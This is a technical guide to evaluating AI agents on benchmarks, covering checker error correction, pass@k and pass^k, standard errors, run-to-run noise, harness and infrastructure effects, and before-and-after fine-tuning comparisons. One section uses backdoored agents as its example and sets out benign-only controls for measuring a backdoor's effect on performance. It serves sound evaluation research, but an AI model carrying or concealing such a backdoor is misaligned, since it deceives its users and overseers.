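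Formatting errors are difficult to judge. Zhu and colleagues count a formatting error as a real failure if the instructions specified the format. This rule seems right, because a program that uses the agent's answer may also depend on the format. If the instructions didn't specify a format, the error is in the checker.

### Reading a sample of successes

Neither audit checked the attempts that the benchmarks recorded as successes, a limit Dong and colleagues state. An audit of failures alone can only raise an agent's score, so the corrected rates for WebArena-Lite could still be too high.

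WebArena appears to accept some bad attempts. Zhu and colleagues report that problems in its string matching overstated agents' performance by 5.2%, though a more detailed passage in their paper gives a range of 1.4% to 5.2% and attributes it partly to the judging model. In one example, the task was to walk from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The agent reported 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, and the judging model accepted this even though the total was 10 minutes less than the reference answer. WebArena therefore makes errors in both directions. These errors may nearly cancel out for one agent but not for another.

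Checking only the final state misses some false successes. *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents in regulated industries, includes an insurance task in which GPT-5.4 mini drafted a request to review a claim and recorded the required notices for that draft. The agent then created a corrected draft and submitted it after the customer confirmed it. The run passed the outcome check because the submitted request had the right contents, but the agent had not met all the process requirements.

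People make mistakes in judging successes too. For *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026), an expert reviewed 30 web-agent attempts that AgentRewardBench's human annotators had labelled successful. The expert considered eight of them failures. In one, the agent had to find a product whose picture was a desktop screenshot, but it chose one with a phone screenshot. The sample is small, but it suggests that a second person should check human labels, including those that researchers use to test judging models.

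Reviewing a small sample of successes can reveal a common fault in the checker but cannot rule out a rare one. If a reviewer reads 30 successes and finds no false ones, up to about 10% of all successes could still be false. If the reviewer reads 60 and finds none, that limit falls to about 5%.

### Correcting a success rate for checker error

Once reviewers have estimated the checker's error rates, a short formula connects the observed success rate with the true one. Let p be the true success rate, a the share of failed attempts that the checker accepts, and r the share of successful attempts that it rejects. Accepted attempts are either real successes that the checker did not reject or failures that it let through, so:

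observed rate = p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (Crayton, 2026) uses the same formula to study how prompts affect false claims. The do-nothing test is a special case of this formula. If doing nothing never truly succeeds, p is 0 and the observed rate equals a. For an agent that does nothing on τ-bench's airline tasks, a is 38%. It is presumably much lower for an agent that tries every task and makes ordinary mistakes, because most of its failures leave the database in a wrong state. So a and r depend on the agent as well as the checker.

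Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate − a) / (1 − a − r)

An agent's observed success rate can be corrected for the checker's errors. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction when the checker is a language model, and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen. If a checker accepts 5% of failures and rejects 20% of successes, an agent with an observed success rate of 40% has a true rate of (0.40 − 0.05) / (1 − 0.05 − 0.20), or about 47%.

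The smaller the divisor, the less reliable the corrected rate, because dividing by a smaller number magnifies any error in the observed rate. In this example the divisor is 0.75, so an error of one point in the observed rate becomes an error of 1.3 points in the corrected one. With a at 30% and r at 40%, the divisor would be 0.3 and the error would become 3.3 points. If a and r add up to 1, the checker accepts failures as often as successes and the correction is undefined, as the derivation in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) shows. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a real case close to that point, in which a judging model recognized only about a fifth of the types of error that a transaction agent made. When such a judge reports no errors, the true error rate could be almost anything, and only human labels can narrow it down.

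In the formula, r is the share of real successes that the checker rejects. It is easy to confuse with the share of recorded failures that were really successes, which is what an audit of those failures measures. In one of the WebArena-Lite runs, the checker accepted 43 attempts and wrongly rejected 14. Those 14 were 11.5% of its 122 recorded failures but 24.6% of the agent's 57 real successes. Using 11.5% as r would give an estimate of about 49 successes instead of 57.

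If the reviewers took their samples from recorded successes and recorded failures, a different formula is simpler:

true rate = observed rate × (1 − share of recorded successes that are wrong) + (1 − observed rate) × share of recorded failures that are wrong

For the same run, this gives 26.1% + 73.9% × 11.5%, or about 34.5%, if every recorded success was real. If a tenth of the recorded successes were wrong, the true rate would be about 32%. This calculation has no division to magnify the errors. But the shares of recorded successes and recorded failures that are wrong both change with the agent's success rate, so an evaluator can't reuse them for another agent.

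### When the checker's errors differ between two agents

If a checker has the same error rates with both agents, the observed difference is the true difference multiplied by 1 − a − r. For the judging model in the earlier example, that factor was 0.7, so a true difference of 30 points was measured as 21.

The WebArena-Lite audit shows that the error rates can differ even when the model is the same. The four runs differ only in the step limit and in whether the prompt included Guide Text, written advice on how to carry out the task:

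| Run | Accepted by the checker | Real successes after review | Share of real successes rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 steps, no Guide Text | 49 | 58 | 15.5% |
| 15 steps, Guide Text | 49 | 61 | 19.7% |
| 25 steps, no Guide Text | 43 | 57 | 24.6% |
| 25 steps, Guide Text | 51 | 63 | 19.0% |

With a limit of 25 steps, the checker counted eight more successes with Guide Text, while the reviewers counted six more. With a limit of 15 steps, the checker counted no difference, while the reviewers counted three more successes with Guide Text. The checker therefore overstated the gain in the first comparison and missed it in the second. All these differences are small enough to be due to chance, and each condition was run only once. Repeating the runs might give different results, but the checker did distort both comparisons in these runs.

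Correcting both agents' scores with an average error rate can make the comparison less accurate. Across the two 25-step runs, the checker rejected 26 of 120 real successes, or 21.7%. Correcting both counts with that rate turns 43 and 51 into about 55 and 65. The difference becomes ten, which is further from the true difference of six than the uncorrected eight. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also distinguishes between using one set of error rates for all models and using separate rates for each. Separate rates are safer for comparing two agents.

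According to Crayton, the checker's net error for each agent, meaning the observed rate minus the true one, is a × (1 − p) − r × p. The observed difference between two agents is therefore the true difference plus the difference between their net errors. In the 25-step runs, again assuming all recorded successes were real, the net errors are −8.5 points without Guide Text and −7.3 points with it, so the checker overstates the gain by 1.2 points.

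Fine-tuning could produce a much larger distortion by changing how an agent writes its answers. Suppose the original agent completes 50% of tasks, but the checker rejects a fifth of its successes because the answers are wrapped in long explanations. Its observed success rate is then 40%. Fine-tuning teaches the agent to answer briefly, so the checker rejects only 5% of its successes, but the training also makes it less capable, and it completes only 45% of tasks. Its observed rate is now 0.95 × 45%, or about 43%, so the score rises by about three points even though the true success rate fell by five. The score can also fall without any loss of ability if fine-tuning on conversations makes an agent wordier.

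A checker with a high overall agreement rate can still be much less accurate under some prompts than others. In Crayton's study, an automatic scorer checked models' responses to six kinds of prompt for false claims. It agreed with a reference model on 92.4% of a balanced sample. Yet among responses that the reference model labelled free of false claims, the scorer flagged 2.6% under one prompt and 33.3% under another. On the same 300 pairs of responses, one effect was 9.3 points by the scorer's labels but 2.3 by the reference model's. The reference was also a language model, so some of the disagreements may be its mistakes.

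Crayton also tried correcting a difference between two prompts by using separate error rates for each, estimated from 48 responses per prompt. The difference was 7 points according to the reference labels, but the corrected estimate ranged from −14.6 to +19.7 points, which is too wide to be useful. Labelling the same cases under both prompts gave a much more precise estimate.

To test the checker on a fine-tuned agent, evaluators can have people judge the original and fine-tuned versions on the same tasks, without knowing which version produced which trajectory. The reviewers should see trajectories the checker marked as successes as well as those it marked as failures. On a benchmark the size of WebArena-Lite, one run of each version produces 330 trajectories to review. If the reviewers find that the checker rejects one version's answers mainly because of their format, the evaluators can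 correct the checker and rescore the saved answers from both versions.

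## Turning repeated runs into a success rate

Language models generate text partly at random, so the same agent can complete 40% of a benchmark's tasks today and 43% tomorrow, even with a perfect checker. Careful evaluators therefore run the agent on each task several times. They then have to combine the results into one success rate and estimate how far it could be from the agent's true rate.

### pass@1, pass@k and pass^k

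Suppose an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. Three measures are in common use:

pass@1 = c / n

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, which is zero if b is larger than a. Pass@1 estimates the chance that one attempt succeeds, pass@k the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k the chance that all k succeed. The benchmark's score is the average over its tasks.

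If an agent succeeds on three of five attempts at a task, its pass@1 is 3/5 = 60%. For k = 2, there are ten ways to choose two of the five attempts. One of these pairs contains only failures and three contain only successes, so pass@2 is 1 − 1/10 = 90% and pass^2 is 3/10 = 30%.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) shows that pass@k estimates are too low on average when they treat the observed success rate as the agent's true chance of success. In this example, that shortcut gives 1 − 0.4² = 84% for pass@2. It includes pairs that repeat the same failed attempt, while the formula above only counts pairs of different attempts. The shortcut also includes pairs that repeat the same successful attempt, which makes pass^2 too high (36% in this example).

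Pass@k makes sense for programming, where a developer can run the unit tests on several attempts and keep one that works. Each customer sees only one attempt by a customer-service agent, so *τ-bench* introduced pass^k, which measures whether an agent handles the same request correctly every time.

Agents with the same pass@1 can have very different pass@5 and pass^5 scores. Suppose one agent always completes half of the tasks and never completes the others. Its pass@1, pass@5 and pass^5 are all 50%. Another agent has a 50% chance of completing each task on any run, so its pass@1 is also 50%, but its pass@5 is 97% and its pass^5 is 3%.

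Real agents are somewhere in between. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several agents ten times each on SWE-bench Verified. DeepSWE-preview, a 32-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for coding, had a pass@1 of 34.4%, a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%. The larger Devstral-2, run in a different harness, scored 63.5%, 76.2% and 49.1% on the same measures.

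*SEATauBench* (2026) divides pass^3 by pass@1 to measure consistency. The same calculation with five attempts gives 45% for DeepSWE-preview and 77% for Devstral-2. But this ratio doesn't depend on how many tasks an agent can complete, so an agent that always completes the same tenth of the tasks and fails the rest scores 100%.

Papers also use different names for these metrics. *When Agents Fail* (2026) uses "Best-of-4" for the share of tasks solved at least once in four attempts, which corresponds to pass@4, and its "Mean-of-4" corresponds to pass@1. Comparing one agent's Best-of-4 with another's Mean-of-4 would be badly misleading.

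### Which attempts count

All these formulas depend on n, and benchmarks differ in how they handle attempts that crash or run out of time. *GDP.xlsx* (2026), a benchmark of professional spreadsheet work, excludes attempts that end in an error, including those that reach its 60-minute limit. *sudo L7* (2026), a test of coding agents, discards attempts that reach its five-hour limit and reruns them. *Trajectory-Level Speculation with Semantic Verification for Tool-Using Agents* (2026) counts failed and incomplete attempts as failures.

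How an evaluator counts time-outs can reverse the result of a fine-tuning experiment. Suppose the original agent succeeds in 50 of 100 attempts and never times out. Fine-tuning makes it much slower, so 30 of 100 attempts time out and 40 of the other 70 succeed. If time-outs count as failures, the success rate falls from 50% to 40%. If the evaluator excludes them, it rises to 57%. Counting them as failures seems right, because the agent had all the allotted time and didn't finish. When a server crash interrupts attempts, rerunning them is reasonable as long as the evaluator reports how many there were.

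Success rates sometimes leave out whole tasks. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because of infrastructure problems. An agent that solves 334 of 477 tasks scores 70%, but it would score 67% on the full set if it failed the other 23.

### Two sources of uncertainty

A score is uncertain because an agent can pass a task on one attempt and fail it on another, and because the benchmark contains only some of the tasks its designers could have written. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), the standard reference on this for language models, treats the tasks as a random sample from a much larger, imaginary collection of similar ones.

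Let xᵢ be the agent's true chance of success on task i, n the number of tasks (no longer the number of attempts), and K the number of attempts per task. The standard error is the typical distance between a score and the true value, and it has two parts:

SE from tasks = √(variance of xᵢ between tasks / n)

SE from attempts = √(average of xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) / (n × K))

total SE = √(SE from tasks² + SE from attempts²)

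The total is easy to calculate even though the true xᵢ are unknown. The evaluator calculates the share of successful attempts for each task, takes the standard deviation of these n shares, and divides it by √n. To get the part due to attempts, the evaluator can replace xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) with c(K − c) / (K(K − 1)), where c is the number of successes on that task. This requires at least two attempts per task, so the evaluator can't separate the two parts with a single run.

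If an agent attempts each of n tasks once and has a success rate of p, the standard error of that rate is roughly √(p(1 − p)/n). Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks, so an agent that solves half of them has a standard error of 6.2 percentage points. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 38% to 62%.

More attempts help, but only up to a point. Miller works through a case in which the agent's chances are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Applied to 66 tasks, it gives these standard errors in percentage points:

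| Attempts per task | From tasks | From attempts | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.6 | 5.0 | 6.2 |
| 2 | 3.6 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| 5 | 3.6 | 2.2 | 4.2 |
| 10 | 3.6 | 1.6 | 3.9 |

Five attempts at each of 66 tasks make 330 attempts. A common mistake is to treat these as 330 independent results, which gives a standard error of 2.8 points instead of 4.2. An evaluator would need 330 different tasks to reduce the standard error to 2.8 points.

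Which error to report depends on the claim. Only the error due to variation between attempts matters for whether an agent would get the same score again on these 66 tasks, but a claim about shell work in general needs the total, which also includes the error due to the choice of tasks. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two parts prediction noise and data noise. Papers often give a "±" without specifying which of them it includes.

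The formulas are unreliable for very low scores, which matters for small fine-tuned models. An agent that fails all 66 tasks has a calculated standard error of zero, but its true success rate could be as high as 4%.

### When related tasks form a cluster

So far the tasks have been independent of each other. If the designer made them in groups, such as several questions about one document or several versions of one task, success on one makes success on the others more likely. The benchmark then contains less information than the number of tasks suggests, and Miller recommends a clustered standard error:

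clustered SE = (1/n) × √(sum over groups of (sum of (task score − average score) within the group)²)

The clustered standard error is about the same as the ordinary one if the scores within each group are unrelated. If they are identical, each group counts as a single task. TIMEWARP, for example, has 231 goals with six website designs each, or 1,386 combinations. An agent with a 50% success rate would have an ordinary standard error of 1.3 points. If it always got the same result with all six designs, the correct standard error would be 3.3 points.

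Miller measured the effect of clustering on three question sets. DROP has 9,622 questions about 588 passages, and clustering tripled its standard error, from 0.44 to 1.34. On RACE-H, another set of reading questions, the increase was only 10%.

SWE-bench, whose tasks come from 12 Python projects, is a less clear case because the need for clustering depends on the claim. Clustering by project is unnecessary for a claim about fixing bugs in those 12 projects, since the bugs are the sample. If the claim is about Python projects in general, the sample is the projects themselves, and 12 is too few for the formula to be reliable.

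Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster, which is why pooling all 330 attempts was wrong. Resampling the results is an alternative to the formulas. *Trajectory-Level Speculation* does this for the difference between two agents by drawing tasks at random with replacement, keeping all attempts at a task together, and recalculating the difference 10,000 times. The same procedure works for one agent's score. The software library *evalci* (2026) includes both clustered errors and resampling.

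### How much identical runs differ

The experiment by Bjarnason and colleagues is the largest direct measurement of the part due to attempts. They tested three models in two harnesses at two temperatures. (Temperature controls how randomly a model picks each token, or word fragment.) They ran each of the 12 configurations ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, producing 60,000 trajectories.

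Within a configuration, the highest and lowest of the ten scores differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. At that median, two runs of the same agent would differ by more than two points about a third of the time. Many papers report improvements of that size from single runs.

These figures leave out the uncertainty from the choice of tasks, because every run used the same 500. Qwen3-32B in the R2E-Gym harness averaged 23.9%, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points between runs. The total standard error of a single run is about 1.9 points, so even with 500 tasks, the choice of tasks must contribute about 1.3 points, roughly as much as the variation between runs.

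Scores varied just as much with the temperature set to zero, which should in theory make a model always pick the most likely token and so repeat itself exactly. Qwen3-32B's scores in R2E-Gym ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% at that setting. Rounding in the computer's arithmetic depends on the hardware and on how the server batches requests, and a tiny rounding difference can change which token is ranked most likely.

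A single differing token can change the rest of the trajectory. In one Django task, two runs at temperature zero produced the same first 93 tokens. Then one continued "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put its change in the wrong place and failed. The second searched the whole directory and fixed the problem.

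A temperature of zero can also make an agent worse. DeepSWE-preview averaged 31.4% at its recommended temperature in one harness and 20.4% at zero, while Devstral-2's average hardly changed. Miller advises against lowering the temperature to reduce noise, partly because this may only replace variation between runs with variation between questions. If a model answers each question correctly with some probability, then at a temperature of zero it always gets a question right when that probability is above one half and always gets it wrong otherwise. The score then depends more on which questions were chosen, and in Miller's example the variance between questions triples.

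Repeating runs is the safer remedy. Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that if the standard deviation between runs is 1.5 points, an evaluator needs nine runs of each agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point improvement, and 36 runs of each for a one-point improvement.

### Memory and processor limits

Repeated runs average out random differences, but they don't correct for a machine that is too small, which affects every run in the same direction. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* reports that the company's Terminal-Bench 2.0 scores didn't match the official leaderboard. As many as 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

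The cause was how Anthropic's system enforced memory and processor limits. Terminal-Bench recommends an amount of memory and processing power for each task. Anthropic's system guaranteed each container that amount but stopped the container as soon as it used more, so even a brief peak in memory use could end an attempt. The official leaderboard's system allowed such peaks.

Anthropic then ran the same Claude model with the same harness and tasks under six settings, from strict enforcement to no limit at all. Three of them show the pattern:

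| Limit | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Three times that amount | 2.1% | No clear change |
| None | 0.5% | 6 points higher |

Extra resources up to three times the recommended amount prevented crashes but didn't clearly raise the score, because most of the attempts that had crashed would have failed anyway. Above three times, the success rate rose by almost four points while errors fell by only 1.6, so the agent must have been solving tasks that it couldn't solve before. On one statistics task, for example, some models begin by installing a large set of Python packages. This works with a generous memory limit, but with a tight one the container runs out of memory during the installation. Other models implement the mathematics themselves and need little memory.

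So a fine-tuned agent that has learned to install packages first could lose points on a small machine but not on a large one. The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory. Five times the baseline memory raised scores there by 1.54 points. Anthropic advises being sceptical of leaderboard differences under three points unless the configurations match. Terminal-Bench's maintainers used Anthropic's method to set the limits in version 4.0, which should reduce this problem there.

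### What the harness changes, and what runs cost

GPT-5.6 Luna's 19-point difference on WebArena showed that the harness can matter more than the model. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) provide the broadest evidence in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, with 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks. Harnesses designed for one benchmark did better than a general-purpose harness in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, where agents reproduce the results of research papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified.

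No harness is best for every model and task. On Online-Mind2Web, Claude models did better with the Browser-Use harness and OpenAI's models did better with SeeAct, so a ranking of models could depend on which harness the evaluator picked. LatchBio's *Why An Open Source Harness Outperforms Claude Code On Frontier Biology Tasks* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 scored 4.6 points higher in the Pi harness than in Claude Code on a benchmark of short biology tasks, but 4.8 points lower on a benchmark of long ones.

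Fine-tuning may make a model depend on the harness it was trained in. DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% in R2E-Gym, its training harness, and 31.4% in a harness that Bjarnason and colleagues wrote and no model had trained on. With ten runs in each harness, this difference is too large to be run-to-run noise, but R2E-Gym may simply be the better harness.

A harness can even leak answers. After paying for their τ-bench runs, Kapoor and colleagues found that one of the benchmark's official harnesses included real test tasks among its worked examples, so they discarded those results.

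All their runs together cost about $40,000, or a little under two dollars each. Running one model through a whole benchmark cost an average of $13 for ScienceAgentBench and over $450 for Online-Mind2Web, the lowest and highest averages, so ten repeats would cost $130 on the first and more than $4,500 on the second. Higher spending didn't reliably raise scores. On Online-Mind2Web, Browser-Use with Claude Sonnet 4 cost $1,577 and SeeAct with GPT-5 cost $171, but their success rates were only two percentage points apart. In 21 of 36 comparisons, giving a model more reasoning effort left its score unchanged or lowered it.

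Dong and colleagues found that median token use per run differed by a factor of seven among six agents that were statistically tied at the top of Terminal-Bench 2.0, so token use is worth reporting beside the success rate.

### When pass/fail stops separating agents

Even with more runs and matched machines, a benchmark may not separate two good agents. Dong and colleagues argue in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks* that pass/fail scoring is often the cause. One reason is that a single pass or fail carries little information. The top ten agents on SWE-bench Verified are within 3.6 points of each other, and none of the 45 possible pairs differs significantly. The other is that an agent can't score higher than a pass, however good its solution is.

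They point out that the top ten agents together solve 91% of the SWE-bench tasks, though each solves only 76% to 80%, and conclude that the tasks still leave room for improvement. This argument is not very convincing for SWE-bench, because OpenAI found flawed tasks in it, some of which models apparently solved from memory. Agents may therefore have little room to score above 80% without relying on memorized answers.

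The evidence from tasks with a measurable result is better. Dong and colleagues rescored existing runs in three ways: as pass or fail, with partial credit up to a reference such as the median human's result, and with further credit for beating the reference. They then counted how many groups of distinguishable agents the top ten formed (for SWE-fficiency, which has only seven models, they used all seven):

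| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Groups with pass/fail | With partial credit | With credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| AlgoTune (faster algorithms) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (faster software) | 36.3% | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| MLE-bench (machine-learning contests) | 10.8% | 4 | 3 | 3 |

Giving runs extra credit for exceeding the reference score helped separate the agents on ALE-Bench, where nearly half the runs beat the median human. On MLE-bench, where few runs beat the reference, pass/fail scoring already separated the agents, and the finer score did so less well.

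Their proposed score for an attempt that passes the basic check is

score = log(result / baseline) / log(reference / baseline)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 3. Suppose a database query takes 8 seconds at first and the reference solution cuts this to 2 seconds. An agent that gets it down to 4 seconds scores 0.5, one that matches the reference scores 1, and one that reaches half a second scores 2. The logarithm gives equal credit for each halving of the time, and the maximum prevents one spectacular result from dominating the average.

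Most agent tasks have no such quantity. Dong and colleagues found none in the tasks they sampled from SWE-bench Verified, OSWorld and τ²-bench. A refund, for example, is either right or wrong, so it can't be more right than the reference.

For long tasks, designers can give credit for intermediate results. *SaaS-Bench* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 106 tasks in business software, each with a weighted list of checkpoints. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 43.9% of the checkpoint credit but fully completed only four tasks (3.8%). GPT-5.5 earned 43.8% and completed two. If fine-tuning damaged either model, the checkpoint score would be much more likely to show it, because the counts of completed tasks are too small to fall by a convincing amount. But a company that needs its invoices sent gains little from a partly finished task, and the checkpoint score depends on weights the designers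 chose.

Some benchmarks turn a graded score into a success rate. An attempt passes *EverydayBench* (2026) if its overall score is at least 85% and no part of it scores below 3, so the success rate depends on the limits the designers chose. Seven of 18 agent benchmarks in *AgentTime* (2026) have no pass/fail rule.

To show that an agent still does its job after fine-tuning, an evaluator needs the strict success rate, because partial credit can stay level while the agent completes fewer tasks, as in WebShop. A graded score is a useful second measure when the success rate is close to zero or its maximum. The evaluator should choose the graded score before seeing the results, because there are many ways to average a list of checkpoints and some will make the agent look better than others.

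### What to hold fixed and report

Even large AI companies rarely make their own scores comparable over time. Dong and colleagues checked 57 reports that seven companies published with their main models. Only about a third of the agent results used the same benchmark, version, set of tasks and harness as the company's previous report. An evaluator who wants to know what fine-tuning changed has to keep all of these the same and record enough for somebody else to repeat the run:

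| Item | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model settings | Exact model version, provider, numerical precision, temperature, reasoning effort and output limit |
| Harness | Name and version, prompts, tools and memory |
| Limits on the agent | Maximum number of steps and maximum time |
| Machine | Guaranteed memory and processors, and the point at which the system stops the container |
| Benchmark | Version, number of tasks, and any tasks left out |
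| Attempts | Number per task, treatment of errors and time-outs, and the standard error with its method |

Model settings are hard to hold fixed. Kapoor and colleagues found that some providers replace a model's weights without changing its name, and that services that resell access may run the same model at different numerical precision. An evaluator who tests the original model through such a service and the fine-tuned one on a local machine may be measuring the effect of precision as well as that of fine-tuning. The output limit can also matter. In the Terminal-Bench 4.0 runs, Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes exceeded its limit, and the maintainers say that a higher setting, which they hadn't switched on, might have helped.

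The benchmark version can affect scores more than any of the noise measured here. In *Benchmarks as Software*, Buchanan, Linderman and Re found defects in 28 of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0. Correcting them for version 2.1 raised the scores of 19 agents by up to 12 points but left their ranking almost unchanged. Someone who took the pre-fine-tuning score from an old leaderboard and ran the fine-tuned agent on the corrected version could therefore report a gain of up to 12 points for a model that had not improved.

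## Comparing an agent before and after fine-tuning

To judge how fine-tuning changed an agent, an evaluator has to decide what to compare it with, which tasks to use and how large a loss would matter. These decisions are best made before the first run, because an evaluator who makes them afterwards can usually find some combination of choices under which the agent kept its performance.

### Choosing what to compare with

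Comparing the fine-tuned agent with the original model measures the total effect of fine-tuning. This comparison is enough for a company deciding whether to replace the old agent with the new one.

It isn't enough to find out what caused a change. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a backdoor damages an agent's normal performance. The backdoored agent differs from the original in two ways, because it has the backdoor and because it has had more training. A benign-only control separates these effects. It is a second copy of the original model that the researcher fine-tunes in the same way on harmless data only. Two invented cases show why it matters:

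| Model | Success rate, case A | Success rate, case B |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 60% | 60% |
| Benign-only control | 68% | 52% |
| Backdoored agent | 61% | 52% |

In case A, the backdoor lowered the agent's score by seven points, but the agent seems to have lost nothing because harmless training alone would have raised its score by eight. In case B, the agent's score fell by eight points, but the backdoor caused none of the drop. A researcher who tested only the original and the backdoored agent would be wrong about the backdoor's effect in both cases.

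The control works only if its training differs from the backdoored agent's in nothing but the backdoor examples. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) notes that if the prompt or token budget changes when a component is removed from an agent, the comparison measures the combined effect of all the changes. A fine-tuned control should therefore have the same training method, learning rate and number of training steps as the backdoored agent. Deleting the backdoor examples would leave the control with less training, so the researcher should replace them with harmless ones. Huang and colleagues include a benign-only control in their AgentDyn experiments. An outside tester who receives only the finished model can't build this control without knowing the training data, and has to use the model from before fine-tuning instead.

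The original agent needs to be run as many times as the fine-tuned one. Jarmak describes a test on five tasks in which one agent configuration led another by 0.054 on a scale from 0 to 1. The whole lead came from one task, on which the other configuration had scored unusually low. After three runs of each configuration, the lead was 0.0035 and the difference on that task had disappeared. Similarly, one unlucky run of the original agent can make fine-tuning look like an improvement.

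### The same harness, prompt and settings for every model

All the models being compared need to run in the same harness, because the harness can change their scores. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites two scores for Claude Opus 4.5 on SWE-bench Pro, 45.9% in a standardized harness and 55.4% in Claude Code. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (Vats and Golev, 2026) found smaller differences, of zero to eight points, when the same model was given the same tasks in different harnesses. Only the largest difference was clearly more than chance. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) reports that a harness can also change which tasks an agent solves without changing its overall score.

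Even a shared harness can favour one of the models. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) describes a test on 15 of τ-bench's shop tasks. Claude Sonnet completed one more task than Claude Haiku in three modes, and three more in a fourth mode that adds worked examples to the prompt. With so few tasks, the wider gap could be noise, but there is good reason to expect such an effect after fine-tuning, because the fine-tuned model has practised with one harness and one prompt format. The safest plan is to run both models in the training harness and again in one that neither has trained on. The prompt should also explain the required format in full, so that the original model doesn't fail only because it doesn't know the format.

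Sampling settings can change whether the fine-tuned model scores higher than the original. Bjarnason and colleagues tested DeepSWE-preview and Qwen3-32B, the model it was fine-tuned from, in the same harness. At the temperatures the models' developers recommend, DeepSWE-preview scored 34.4% and Qwen3-32B scored 23.9%. At a temperature of zero, DeepSWE-preview scored lower, with 19.2% against 22.3%. Both results are based on ten runs, so neither is likely to be due to chance. The main comparison should use the settings that the agent's users will have.

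The scoring software has to be identical too. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, changed only the filter that extracts the final answer from a model's text, and one model's score on a set of school maths problems rose from 23.2% to 56.6% on the same output.

### Choosing the tasks

An evaluator needs held-in tasks, which are the same kinds of task used in fine-tuning, and held-out tasks, which are other kinds. For an agent fine-tuned on shell work, new shell tasks are held-in, and database or web tasks are held-out. If the agent's score drops on the held-in tasks, the training failed at its purpose. If the score drops only on the held-out tasks, the training made the agent narrower. This happened to a model that Zhang and colleagues trained on database tasks, which almost stopped completing household chores.

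Tests of general ability are a useful addition because they cost little to run and contain many questions. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) used six question sets on subjects such as advanced science, mathematics and following precise instructions. Together they had 25,282 questions, enough to detect losses as small as 0.3 points. No agent benchmark is nearly this precise. But a model answers these questions without tools, so it could keep its score and still lose the ability to recover from a failed command.

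None of the test tasks should be in the fine-tuning data. Suppose a benchmark has 165 tasks, 30 of which are in the training data, and an agent completes 40% of both those 30 and the other 135 before fine-tuning. Afterwards it completes 90% of the 30 but only 34% of the 135. Its overall score rises to 44%, although its success rate on the tasks it wasn't trained on has fallen by six points.

To check whether the fine-tuning data overlaps with the benchmark, the evaluator can search it for each task's identifier, its instruction and distinctive strings from its reference solution. A plain text search misses paraphrases, so it also helps to look for shared sources, such as the same code project or database. The evaluator should remove any overlapping tasks from both models' scores. Tasks that were already in the original model's training data, such as the SWE-bench tasks whose fixes OpenAI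 found models could reproduce from memory, distort the comparison less, because both models start with the same advantage unless fine-tuning makes the model forget them.

### Counting the tasks gained and lost

Both models attempt the same tasks, so the evaluator can compare them task by task. The WebArena-Lite audit provides real counts to practise on. They come from two runs of GPT-5.5 with and without written guidance, not from a fine-tuned model, but the arithmetic is the same. With a limit of 25 steps, *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* gives these results after human review:

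| | Succeeded with guidance | Failed with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeded without guidance | 43 | 14 |
| Failed without guidance | 20 | 88 |

The agent completed 57 of 165 tasks before fine-tuning and 63 after, a rise of 3.6 percentage points. Both runs had the same result on 131 tasks, so the difference comes entirely from the other 34, of which 20 changed from failure to success and 14 from success to failure.

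If the guidance made no difference overall, each flip would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss, like a coin toss. The chance of at least 20 heads in 34 tosses is 19.6%. Doubling it to include equally uneven splits in the other direction gives a p-value of 0.39. This is the exact sign test, also called the exact McNemar test. A result is usually considered significant if the p-value is below 0.05. With 34 flips, that would take a split of at least 24 to 10, a difference of 8.5 points.

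Pairing makes the test more sensitive because it removes the effect of differences in task difficulty, which both models face. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) compared 40 pairs of models and found that an unpaired test typically needed 2.15 times as many questions as a paired one. For the WebArena-Lite runs, the factor is 2.2.

A paired test requires the result for each task, not just the totals. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) reports that a paired test was not possible because results for individual problems were not linked across conditions. The tasks must also be identical, not just share a name. Jarmak rejected one of her planned comparisons because one side altered the code repository before the agent saw it.

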